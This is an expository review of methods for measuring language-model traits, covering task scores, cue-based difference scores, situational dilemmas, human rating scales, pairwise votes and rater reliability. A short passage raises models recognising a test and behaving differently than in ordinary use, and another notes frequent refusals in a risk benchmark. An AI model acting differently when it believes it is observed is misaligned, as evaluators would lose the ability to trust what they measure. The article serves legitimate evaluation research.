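# Language model traits in task performance and in human perception

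## What a model trait is and where it can be observed

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Developers build one in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations, or reward some of its responses and penalise others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as refining both what a model can do and how it behaves. Two models with much the same knowledge can therefore behave differently. For example, one may give much shorter answers than the other, or decline a borderline request that the other accepts.

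Researchers and users call such differences traits. Researchers can measure them in broadly two ways, by giving the model tasks and scoring the results by a fixed rule, or by asking people how its responses seem to them. The two methods often give conflicting results. How to interpret a conflict depends on what a trait is and what each method measures.

### A trait as a pattern in behaviour

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, offer a definition that makes no claim about what goes on inside the model. It is behaviourist, meaning that it looks only at inputs and outputs. A researcher collects pairs of contexts *c* (the prompt and whatever came before it) and responses *r*. A trait measure *m* is any function that turns the whole collection into a score *s*:

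m(⟨(c₀, r₀), …, (cₙ, rₙ)⟩) = s

The trait is the score, *s*. For truthfulness, the collection might be a few hundred questions with the model's answers, and *s* might be the percentage of answers that human readers judge to be true. The definition doesn't specify who or what does the judging.

One response is not enough to show a trait, since a model's output varies from one run to the next and a careless model will sometimes give a careful answer. Ward and colleagues therefore also require consistency. They draw many samples of behaviour, score each, and take the average squared distance of those scores from *s*. The smaller this number, the more consistently the model shows the trait. They asked several OpenAI models 100 yes-or-no questions about LGBTQ people and repeated the test 100 times. GPT-4 gave fewer hostile answers than GPT-3.5 and GPT-3, and its scores varied less. A narrow spread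 can mislead, however, because the spread shrinks as the test gets longer. A model that answered at random would score close to 50 percent every time on a long enough test, so scores also need to be compared with what chance alone would produce.

A model can also show a trait on some prompts and not on others. Ward and colleagues put ten exchanges, some good and some bad, at the start of a conversation and checked whether the model continued in the same way. They call a trait stationary if the earlier exchanges make no difference and reflective if the model mirrors them. GPT-4's harmfulness was roughly stationary, but it became less truthful as the run of untruthful exchanges grew longer. The distinction does not depend on these particular results, which may not hold for current systems because the models are old and the answers were multiple-choice.

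More recent evidence supports this. For *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,200 scenarios that force a choice between two sensible courses of action, such as sorting a set of files first or working from the pile. The scenarios covered 20 patterns of behaviour in four settings: the model says what it would do itself, gives everyday advice, advises on a task, or carries the task out. They compared the resulting profiles using correlation, which ranges from 1 when two lists of scores rise and fall together exactly, through 0 when they have no linear relationship, to −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Within a single setting, two halves of the scenarios gave nearly the same profile (a correlation of 0.93). Between settings, the average correlation was 0.76 and the lowest was 0.37. The patterns were therefore repeatable, but a model's profile when it gives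 advice only partly predicted its profile when it does the work.

Under the behaviourist definition, a warm model is one whose responses are warm across many prompts, whatever the cause. "Trait" in this sense implies much less than "personality" does in psychology. *LLMs Aren’t Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) lists six characteristics of a human personality trait: it is internal to the person, is stable over time, is consistent across situations, distinguishes one person from another, influences behaviour, and fairly summarises that behaviour. The paper then reviews studies that give models tests of the Big Five, the standard human personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and concludes that the models' answers fully meet none of the six. For instance, most models score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, so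 the scores do little to distinguish them, and a test item about leaving one's belongings around doesn't sensibly apply to a program. This is a strong objection to treating a test score as a model's personality, but a much weaker one to the behaviourist definition. The paper itself recommends describing models by how they function in particular settings.

### Traits and capabilities

A capability is what a system can do, and how well. A trait concerns what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, who use the word "propensity" for such tendencies, give the difference a mathematical form. The usual model of a test question makes the probability of success

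P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the ability of whoever takes the test, *b* the difficulty of the question, *a* a number that sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ a function that converts any number into a probability. More ability always helps. For a tendency, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves together, one rising and one falling. Leaving out a scaling factor, this gives

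P ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and a model is likely to succeed only when θ is between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The 50 percent chance is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless model takes the 1 percent chance and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, even though both can do the arithmetic.

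The width of the acceptable band depends on the task. Suppose a model favours red over blue and must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can favour red much more strongly and still choose correctly. A wrong answer alone could come from either a lack of ability or a tendency, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made their test questions easy.

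Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, depends heavily on capability. It is also a trait under Ward and colleagues' definition, because it is a score on a collection of responses and usually changes little when the measurement is repeated.

### Four places to look

Liu and colleagues explain that personality psychologists distinguish between what people report about themselves, what observers say about them, and how they behave. With language models, it helps to further divide behaviour by whether the task has a right answer.

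**Task performance** is how a model does on set tasks, scored by applying a fixed rule to its answers. Typically, a program compares each answer with a key. Standard benchmarks are widely used tests of this type, such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Researchers usually report results as accuracy or an error rate, and state differences in percentage points. A fall from 80 percent to 76 percent is 4 percentage points, or 5 percent of the starting value. Tasks can also test a model's manner instead of its knowledge, as Liu and colleagues' scenarios do, provided someone has decided beforehand which manner each choice represents.

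**Features of open-ended text** are measured in responses that have no single correct form, such as advice. A program counts words, headings, exclamation marks or stock apologies. The only matter of opinion is what to count.

**Self-report** is a model's answers to a questionnaire about its own tendencies. Typically, the model rates a statement such as "I tend to add warnings" from 1 to 5, and the ratings are added up using a scoring key. The score is based only on these answers, without observing how the model behaves elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between such scores and the choices the same models made in scenarios.

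**Human perception** is how people judge a model's responses. Human raters may score each response against a written statement ("this response is warm") or vote for the better of two responses to the same prompt. A trait measured this way is a perceived trait. Because human raters are expensive and slow, researchers often substitute an AI judge, a language model that scores other models' responses on the same statements. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI judges to estimate the Big Five traits that come across in a model's dialogue, and explicitly does not treat the scores as the model's "true" personality. How well an AI judge's scores match human perception has to be tested separately.

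A study can observe traits in several of these places at once. For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) uses questionnaire answers, word counts, human ratings and AI judges' scores for the same 25 models.

### An invented example

Two imaginary models, A and B, answer the same 100 questions. Some concern a user's own troubles, such as a lost passport or a sprained ankle, and others are factual questions. Both models answer the same 80 correctly. Their answers are identical except that B opens each one with "I am sorry you are facing this, and I want to help." All the figures below are invented.

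| Measurement | Scorer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance: correct answers out of 100 | Answer key | 80 | 80 |
| Text feature: average words per answer | Counting program | 50 | 62 |
| Self-report: "I respond with sympathy", from 1 to 5 | The model itself | 4 | 4 |
| Human perception: average warmth rating, from 1 to 5 | Human raters | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The answer key finds no difference at all, even question by question. It has no means of finding one, because the rule looks at the answer and ignores the sentence before it. A different rule, one that gave a point for any expression of sympathy, would separate the models completely. (The total can also hide differences in knowledge. Had A and B each got a different 80 right, both would still have scored 80 percent.)

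The extra sentence raises the word count by 12, but the count doesn't show what the sentence is for. A 12-word legal disclaimer would raise it by the same amount. Searching for the word "sorry" would be a better way to detect sympathy, but it would miss a model that expressed sympathy in some other way.

The set-up does not determine how either model would answer the questionnaire. Post-training may have taught both to describe themselves as sympathetic, and the table is based on that assumption. The equal scores would then mislead anyone who took them as a description of behaviour.

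The raters notice the sympathy, and their ratings depend on where it appears. It may seem kind before advice on a sprained ankle but absurd before the boiling point of water, so a different mix of questions could shrink or reverse B's lead. The raters might not notice the 20 wrong answers unless they knew the subject or looked the answers up. If 60 of 100 raters voted for B over A, the vote would not record their reason, which might be the sympathy or just B's greater length.

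Studies that correlate measures across models need many models. With only A and B, any two measures that both separate the models correlate at exactly 1 or −1, because two points always lie on a straight line. If a measure gives A and B equal scores, its correlation with any other measure is undefined.

### When the measurements disagree

In social science, a construct is a quantity, such as warmth or mathematical ability, that cannot be measured directly the way height can. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language model benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the usual check is that two measures of the same construct should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with measures of a different construct.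 If two measures that share a name fail this check, one of them may be faulty, or they may measure different constructs.

Which explanation is more likely depends partly on the trait. Whether model A gives the correct boiling point of water is the same whoever reads the answer, so if raters believed that A had got 95 questions right when it had not, the raters would be mistaken. Warmth consists at least partly in leading a reader to infer friendly intentions. If no reader finds a response warm, then it isn't warm, even if it contains many sympathetic words, and counting those words is a poor way to measure warmth. Human ratings of warmth can still be wrong, for example when a small panel differs from the people who will use the model. Some traits have elements of both kinds, such as sycophancy, which Bengio and colleagues define as a tendency to flatter or validate users even at the cost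 of inaccurate or harmful information. A researcher can check a reply for inaccuracy against the facts, but whether it flatters depends in part on who receives it.

Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with people. Liu and colleagues cite research in which self-reports and behavioural measures of the same trait, such as self-control or appetite for risk, correlate at only about 0 to 0.20. *Self-reported impulsivity does not predict response caution* found no link between how impulsive people said they were and how cautiously they responded in quick-choice tasks. It attributes this to what psychologists call the "jingle" problem, where one word covers what may be separate things. On that reading, neither measure is wrong, and they shouldn't be expected to agree.

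When a behavioural measure and a questionnaire disagree, the behavioural measure is not necessarily the sounder one. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that, among French pupils at low-income schools, questionnaires predicted relevant outcomes better than the behavioural task did. The questionnaire that teachers filled in did best, although researchers had expected it to do worst. One reason the study gives for such mismatches, drawn from work on self-control, is that a questionnaire covers typical behaviour, while a task captures a person's best effort on one occasion. A benchmark and a rating of a model's everyday replies may differ in a similar way.

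Repeating each measurement helps explain why two measures of a trait disagree. Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two panels of raters can't agree on which models are warm, we learn very little from their disagreement with a word count. If both measures are reliable and still disagree, the cause is more likely to be a consistent bias in one of them, or a difference in what they measure, than random error. For accuracy, researchers can usually tell which of those two it is by checking against a sound answer key. Warmth has no answer key, so researchers have to decide whether they are studying the wording of a response or its effect on readers.

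## Measuring a trait from performance on tasks

The moves a model makes in a game can reveal a trait, even though the final score measures only skill. Two models with equal scores may have played very differently.

### Two scores from one game

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) turned seven cognitive psychology experiments into text and ran them on 35 models, all now long out of date. They separated performance metrics, the scores a participant tries to raise, from behavioural metrics, which describe how the participant approaches the task.

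One of the seven is the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, which psychologists use to measure people's willingness to take risks. In the text version, the model gets 30 imaginary balloons, one at a time. Each puff adds a point but may burst the balloon, which is then worth nothing. The model can stop at any time and keep its points. The three types of balloon have a 1 in 8, 1 in 32 or 1 in 128 chance of bursting on the first puff, and the chance rises with every puff. The performance metric is the average number of points, and the behavioural metric is the average number of times the model tried to inflate a balloon.

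Two players can earn the same average score while taking different risks. Suppose a balloon is equally likely to burst on any of 32 puffs. A cautious player who always stops after 8 puffs keeps 8 points three times in four, which averages 6 points per balloon. A bold player who always stops after 24 keeps 24 points one time in four, which also averages 6. The best plan is to stop after 16, for an average of 8. Average points can't distinguish the cautious player from the bold one, but the number of puffs attempted can, since it averages about 7 per balloon for the first and about 15 for the second.

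Coda-Forno and colleagues report that the real models were more extreme, either taking no risks at all or always risking everything. Two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2-70, one with post-training for conversation and one without, had the same score but opposite attitudes to risk. Players earn nothing if they never inflate a balloon or if they never stop inflating it. In Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' terms, these two kinds of player fall on opposite sides of the acceptable band, and the total score doesn't show which side a player is on.

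Even the behavioural metric required a choice about which balloons to count. Psychologists usually count only the balloons that didn't burst when they test people. Coda-Forno and colleagues counted all of them, because some models kept inflating every balloon until it burst.

A model can also score well without showing a behaviour such as exploration. In another experiment, the player chooses between two slot machines after seeing a few payouts from each. Almost all of the seven best-known models earned more than people did, yet most of them hardly explored and kept choosing the machine that had paid better so far. A third experiment offers choices such as $500 now or $550 in a year, and has no separate performance metric because patience is a matter of preference.

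### The same questions with and without a cue

Ordinary test questions don't come with a series of moves to inspect. Researchers can still get a trait score from them by asking each question twice, once as it stands and once with a cue that shouldn't affect the answer. If e₀ is the error rate without the cue and e₁ the error rate with it, the trait score is the difference:

D = e₁ − e₀

Suppose the trait is carelessness under time pressure, and the cue is a sentence in which the user mentions being in a hurry. If a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong without the sentence and 28 wrong with it, D is 18 percentage points. Both conditions use the same questions, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Tests of other traits use other cues. For example, tests of sycophancy often add a user's mistaken belief.

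A low baseline score can distort D. In this invented comparison, the cue makes exactly one in five of each model's correct answers wrong and corrects none of the wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the cue, out of 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Correct answers that the cue spoils | 18 | 8 |
| Correct with the cue | 72 | 32 |
| D, in percentage points | 18 | 8 |
| D as a share of baseline accuracy | 20% | 20% |

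Models A and B are equally susceptible, but D alone makes A look more than twice as careless because B had fewer correct answers to lose. Dividing D by the baseline accuracy, 1 − e₀, removes the distortion in this case.

It doesn't work if B was guessing. Suppose the questions have four options, and B can answer 20 of them and guesses on the other 80, getting 20 of those right by luck. B still scores 40. Its guesses are right a quarter of the time with or without the cue, so the cue can only lower its score on the 20 questions it can answer. B loses one in five of those, or 4, and 4 divided by 40 is 10 percent, half the true figure.

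Trying to fix this by keeping only the questions that B got right the first time creates an error in the other direction. About 15 of the 20 lucky guesses would be wrong on a second attempt even without the cue, and a researcher might blame the cue. It is safer to ask the plain version several times, keep the questions that the model gets right every time, and compare the cued answers with another plain run.

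The design also works when there are no errors to count. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. They varied the sure amount to find where each model switched between the two, then changed only who would receive the tokens. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, switched at about 9.6 tokens when playing for itself but at 7.8 when playing for a person, so it was more cautious with the person's tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.5 for every recipient. Five of the nine models treated recipients differently.

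Changing one thing at a time also lets researchers check whether effects add up. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, making the recipient a person moved the switching point 0.39 tokens towards caution, and converting the tokens into money moved it 0.67 in the same direction. Making both changes together moved it 1.06, the sum of the two separate effects.

### Everyday dilemmas and the human majority

People often want advice from a model, and advice has no answer key. The Google Research-led study *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used people's choices as the standard instead. It used situational judgement tests, in which the respondent reads about a realistic dilemma and says what to do.

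The researchers began with 260 statements from published questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They dropped 99 that didn't describe a behaviour a model could recommend, such as sweating when anxious, and reworded the rest as advice. For example, a statement about trying to see the other person's side when upset became a recommendation that upset people should do this. Without the rewording, a model might take "the other person's side" to mean the user's side.

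A language model then wrote 16 scenarios for each statement, with one action that fitted the statement and one that went against it. Three people checked each scenario, and the researchers kept the 2,357 of 2,576 that all three approved. For each scenario, ten people from a pool of 550, mostly in the United States and Britain, chose the better action. Each of 25 models answered every scenario 20 times in its own words, and an AI judge decided which action each answer recommended.

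For each scenario, let *h* be the share of people who chose the action that shows the trait, and *m* the share of the model's answers that recommended it. The model agrees with the human majority if both shares are on the same side of one half:

(h − 0.5)(m − 0.5) > 0

If nine of the ten people chose the empathetic action and the model recommended it in 12 of 20 answers, the product is 0.4 × 0.1. This is positive, so the model agrees. If the model had recommended it in only 8 answers, it would disagree. The final score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model agrees, counting only scenarios where at least 80 percent of people chose the same action.

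When all ten people agreed, the large models nearly always gave the same answer, according to a summary of the project on Google's research site (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026, *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*). When only eight of the ten agreed, even some leading models gave the opposite answer in 15 to 20 percent of scenarios. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) often did little better than chance. The small panels may explain some of the disagreement at eight out of ten. If 60 percent of the population favoured an action, about one panel in six would favour it by at least eight to two.

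To find out which traits a model has too much or too little of, which the percentage doesn't show, Taubenfeld and colleagues read through the cases where models and people disagreed. In one scenario, a manager was as frightened of layoffs as the team was. Nine of the ten people advised hiding the fear, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it. In another, a cheap trip to Iceland was on sale for five more minutes, and the user hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people said to wait, but xAI's Grok 4 said to book. The researchers concluded that models tend to encourage emotional openness at work where people prefer composure, to favor harmony where people would assert themselves, and occasionally to act on impulse. These patterns are based on selected examples, so it is unclear how common each one is.

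The researchers also found that models were overconfident. Even when people split almost evenly, a model usually recommended the same action in more than 90 percent of its answers. "Overconfident" here describes this repetition, not how certain the answers sounded. The prompt encouraged models to commit to one action. A model that found one option slightly better could reasonably choose it all 20 times, and a person asked the same question 20 times might do the same. The finding matters most for anyone who wants a model to stand in for a varied population, as in a simulated survey. The side a model took in these divided cases varied a good deal, even among leading models.

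### Answering correctly once and every time

Consistency is desirable when a question has only one right answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested the consistency of 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers compared a lenient score, which gives credit for at least one success in several attempts, with a strict score, which requires success on every attempt at every variant.

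The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single attempt. All five reached 100 percent on the lenient score but averaged 85.8 percent on the strict score. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Most of these failures therefore came from models that could do the task, but not reliably. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

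A small error rate can produce a large gap between how often a model is right at least once in four attempts and how often it is right all four times. If the attempts are independent and the model is right on each with probability *p*, these probabilities are 1 − (1 − p)⁴ and p⁴. When *p* is 0.97, the first is above 99.99 percent and the second is 88.5 percent. A model that always failed the same 3 percent of questions and always passed the rest would also average 97 percent, but it would be right all four times on 97 percent of questions. A user could learn which questions not to give that model, whereas the first model might fail on any question.

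Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and a failure would look absurd, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail in daily use. The gap between the lenient and strict scores is more informative than either score alone.

Averages can also hide a tendency that depends on the situation. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about risk at $10, but at $10 million it gave up about 8 percent of the gamble's average value for certainty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10 percent at $10 and 24 percent at $10 million. A company that tested either model only on small sums would underestimate its caution with large ones, and an average over all the sums would not accurately describe its behavior with either.

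### Fixed options and artificial settings

Fixed options make answers easy to score, but they leave out whatever the researcher didn't think of. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, a pension fund manager must choose between a safe investment and a risky one. In a sample answer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose the safe one and added that a mixture of investments would probably be best if the rules allowed it, but the score includes only the safe choice. Refusals are even harder to interpret. Mikaelson and colleagues treat the newer Opus 5.5's very frequent refusals as extreme aversion to risk, although a model that refuses hasn't chosen the safe option either.

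The layout of a question can affect a model's answers as much as its content does. Showing Opus 5 all eleven sure amounts together, instead of one at a time, moved its switching point by 1.46 tokens on a gamble worth 10, compared with 1.10 for having it play for a person instead of itself. This change in layout had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Free responses avoid some of these problems, but they need a judge, and Taubenfeld and colleagues still had to steer their models towards one of two actions.

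A model might also recognise a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. A choice between a sure 9 tokens and a gamble on 20 is obviously an experiment. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore added 13 realistic scenarios, though they take no position on whether any model treated them as real. Opus 5 was strongly averse to risk in six of the 13, while most other models stayed close to neutral in almost all of them. These results can't show whether Opus 5 behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the realistic scenarios also introduced legal duties and long-term consequences that could justify caution. A cleaner experiment would keep the decision and its consequences the same and change only the signs that the model is being tested.

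A separate problem is that a model may recognise questions that were in its training data. Coda-Forno and colleagues used a program to generate most of their tasks anew. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and published only about a fifth of them.

### Telling a trait from an ability

A score meant to measure a trait may depend on ability. Mikaelson and colleagues ran their token gamble on 15 OpenAI models of different ages and sizes. Among the full-size models, the switching point rose from 7.6 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.5 for GPT-5.6, which counts as neutral on their scale. The researchers suspect the switching point rose mainly because the models became better at working out the average value of a gamble, and more inclined to do so, rather than because they became less cautious. Older models came closer to neutral when they could reason in writing first or when they saw all the offers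 side by side, both of which make the calculation easier.

If that is right, some of GPT-4.1's apparent caution was a failure to do the arithmetic. That explanation doesn't fit Opus 5 in the pension scenario, where it correctly identified the risky fund as having the higher average return but still rejected it. Its answer cited the teachers who would bear the loss, though a model's written reasons may not be its actual ones.

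Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to hold ability constant by using easy questions and giving each of 12 models the same questions under seven instructions, ranging from a strong push in one direction to a strong push in the other. Since the model and the questions stay the same, a change in the answers should reflect a change in tendency. They then estimate the strength of the tendency as the value that makes the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

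A model's pattern of errors shows how strong a trait is. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes two questions about cooperation that illustrate this. In one, working alone instead of sharing computers means missing a deadline and losing a $500 fee. In the other, refusing to coordinate with other servers lets a virus destroy the model's own server and bankrupt the company. A model that works alone in the first case but cooperates in the second has a strong bias against cooperation, and one that refuses in both has an extreme bias.

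The measured strength of a trait correlated with the instructed strength at 0.9 or higher for most combinations of model and trait. Exceptions included GPT-4o on introversion, where the correlation was 0.60. Llama 3.2 still tended not to answer questions beyond its knowledge when instructed to answer them, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues can't tell whether it resisted the instruction or was unable to follow it. The method reduces the confusion between trait and ability but doesn't remove it.

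Romero and colleagues have extended the approach to 28 tendencies and 8,376 questions. One language model wrote the questions, each with an intended range of acceptable tendency, and a second model judged the range without seeing the first model's label. The two models' ranges matched exactly at both ends for 30.5 percent of questions, and both ends were within one level, on a seven-level scale, for 83.2 percent. This comparison checks whether the labels are consistent. The researchers have not yet used the questions to measure any model.

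Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether trait scores help predict a model's performance when ability scores are already known. They took 360 questions about short passages, half of them unanswerable from the passage, and trained a program to predict which ones a model would get right. They measured its success as the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Using only the abilities that each question demanded, the program averaged 0.67 to 0.69. Adding how far a model could answer beyond its knowledge and still get each question right raised this by just under 0.02. On six existing benchmarks not designed around a trait, adding three tendencies improved predictions by 0.019 when the program had not been trained on the benchmark, and by almost nothing when it had.

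## Measuring a trait from people's impressions

Researchers turn people's impressions of a model into scores using either rating scales or votes between pairs of responses.

### Rating scales

A rating scale usually has several statements, or items, for each trait. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) measured a chatbot's warmth with two items, "The chatbot was warm" and "The chatbot was good-natured." Participants rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two similar items were about whether the chatbot was competent and capable.

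Each participant's score for a trait is the average of their ratings, so someone who marks 6 for "warm" and 5 for "good-natured" gives the chatbot a warmth score of 5.5. The chatbot's score is the average over all participants. Some scales also include items with the opposite meaning, such as "the chatbot was cold". Researchers reverse these ratings before averaging, so that a 2 becomes a 6 and a person who agrees with everything ends up near the middle. Other scales use a slider, or a row of points between two opposite words.

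Several items are better than one because the wording of any single item can skew the answers. To check that the items belong together, researchers calculate Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who give a high mark on one item also give high marks on the others. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, report an alpha of 0.95 for their warmth scale. This means each person answered the warmth items consistently, though two people could still disagree completely about how warm the chatbot was.

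Studies often measure warmth and competence together because of the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002. It proposes that people judge social groups on these two dimensions. Roughly, warmth is about whether others mean well, and competence is about whether they can carry out what they intend. A group can score high on one and low on the other, so each dimension needs its own items.

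Researchers now apply warmth and competence to chatbots too, but they disagree about how much warmth matters. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites work in which warmth influenced trust in AI more than competence did. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot. These findings could both be right, because trust and acceptance are different outcomes. Other scales measure narrower traits, such as the Social Sycophancy Scale for flattery.

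### Votes between two responses

People use rating scales differently, and one person's 5 may be another's 6. A vote avoids this problem because the voter only has to say which of two responses is better, or which is warmer if that is the question. Simply counting wins would be unfair, however, because a model that faced weak opponents would win more often. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each model a strength, γ, and assuming that

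P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, mostly use an equivalent version with *u*, the logarithm of the strength:

P(i beats j) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Only the difference between two scores affects the prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary.

Suppose model A beats model B in 75 of 100 votes, and B beats model C in 60 of 100. If C has a strength of 1, B's must be 1.5, because 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) is 60 percent. A's must be 4.5, because 4.5 / (4.5 + 1.5) is 75 percent. Nobody has compared A with C, but the formula predicts that A would win 4.5 / (4.5 + 1), or 82 percent, of the votes between them.

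Now suppose that 100 people compare A with C, and A wins only 70 times. No set of strengths matches all three results exactly, so a program finds the strengths that make all the votes together most probable. Those strengths are 2.94 for A, 1.24 for B and 1 for C.

| Comparison | Actual votes | Fitted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 75 of 100 | 70% |
| B against C | B wins 60 of 100 | 55% |
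| A against C | A wins 70 of 100 | 75% |

Ties need their own scoring rule. *OSCAR* (2026), which ranks six models from 1,689 human votes, counts a tie as half a win for each model.

Arena, formerly LMArena, runs a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two models and vote. Its ranking software, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, fits a Bradley–Terry model and calculates a margin of error for each score. It can also apply style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, to appear in the ranking. If all 1,000 votes compared it with one equally good opponent, its share of wins would still be uncertain by about 3 percentage points in either direction. Leading models can differ by less than that, and *Dropping Just a Handful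 of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing a few votes can change which models are at the top of such a ranking.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that all the language models fit on a single line from weakest to strongest. As Fang and colleagues point out, no set of strengths can describe preferences that go round in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors. A single score can also hide disagreement among voters. If half of the voters choose a chatty model over a terse one 90 percent of the time, and the other half do so 10 percent of the time, the two models tie, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart.

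A vote only compares models with each other, so one of three cold models will still be voted the warmest. A rating scale at least lets people say that none of them is warm.

### Agreement between raters

The simplest check on human judgements is how often two people give the same answer. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), research assistants marked whether a chatbot had raised particular considerations in a conversation, and pairs of them agreed about 72.9 percent of the time. Such a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would agree by chance. Two people who each said "yes" at random 80 percent of the time would agree on 68 percent of their answers.

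Reliability gets around this by comparing how much the responses differ from each other with how much the raters differ about the same response. We can think of a rating as the response's average standing among all possible raters, plus one person's departure from that average. When a researcher averages *n* independent raters, the first part stays the same, while the departures partly cancel and their variance falls to 1/*n* of its size. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *n* raters has reliability

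Rₙ = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored 140 speech samples from language learners. A single rater's reliability for fluency was 0.371. The formula gives a reliability of 0.86 for the average of ten such raters and 0.98 for all 80, which matches the study's figure for the full panel.

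People's judgements of language models can be similarly noisy. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated qualities such as how well a model's interpretation preserved nuance, and single raters had reliabilities of 0.49 to 0.55. If one rater's reliability is 0.5, the average of nine raters' scores has a reliability of 0.9.

Split-half reliability is another way to get the figure for a whole panel. The researcher divides the raters at random into two groups, averages each group's ratings and correlates the two sets of averages. Because each group has only half the raters, the researcher then applies the formula with *n* = 2 to estimate the reliability of the full panel. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) used random halves of 3.38 million survey sessions in which people rated the personalities of characters.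 The halves correlated at 0.865 on average across traits. The paper adds that the impressions are therefore reproducible but not necessarily accurate. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the raters make.

Agreement can be low even when people answer carefully. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), each participant judged 30 scenarios. The average of three or four raters had a reliability of only 0.44, but a participant's pattern of judgements in one half of their scenarios correlated at 0.66 with their pattern in the other half. Much of the disagreement therefore came from stable differences between people. For a trait such as warmth, these differences may be worth reporting, because they show that a model seems warm to some users and not to others.

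More raters also can't make up for too few responses, because even a very precise average rating for one response reveals little about the model's other responses.

### The highest correlation a noisy measure allows

Random error in either of two measures pulls the correlation between them towards zero. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the standard relation:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(Rₓ × Rᵧ)

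Here Rₓ and Rᵧ are the reliabilities of the two measures, and r(true) is the correlation they would have without random error. Since r(true) can't be higher than 1, the highest correlation we can expect to observe is √(Rₓ × Rᵧ).

Suppose human ratings of warmth have a reliability of 0.64 and a questionnaire that the models fill in has a reliability of 0.81. The ceiling on their observed correlation is √(0.64 × 0.81), or 0.72. An observed correlation of 0.36 is half of that ceiling, so the estimated true correlation is 0.50. If the second measure were a word count, which comes out the same every time, its reliability would be 1 and the ceiling would be √0.64, or 0.80.

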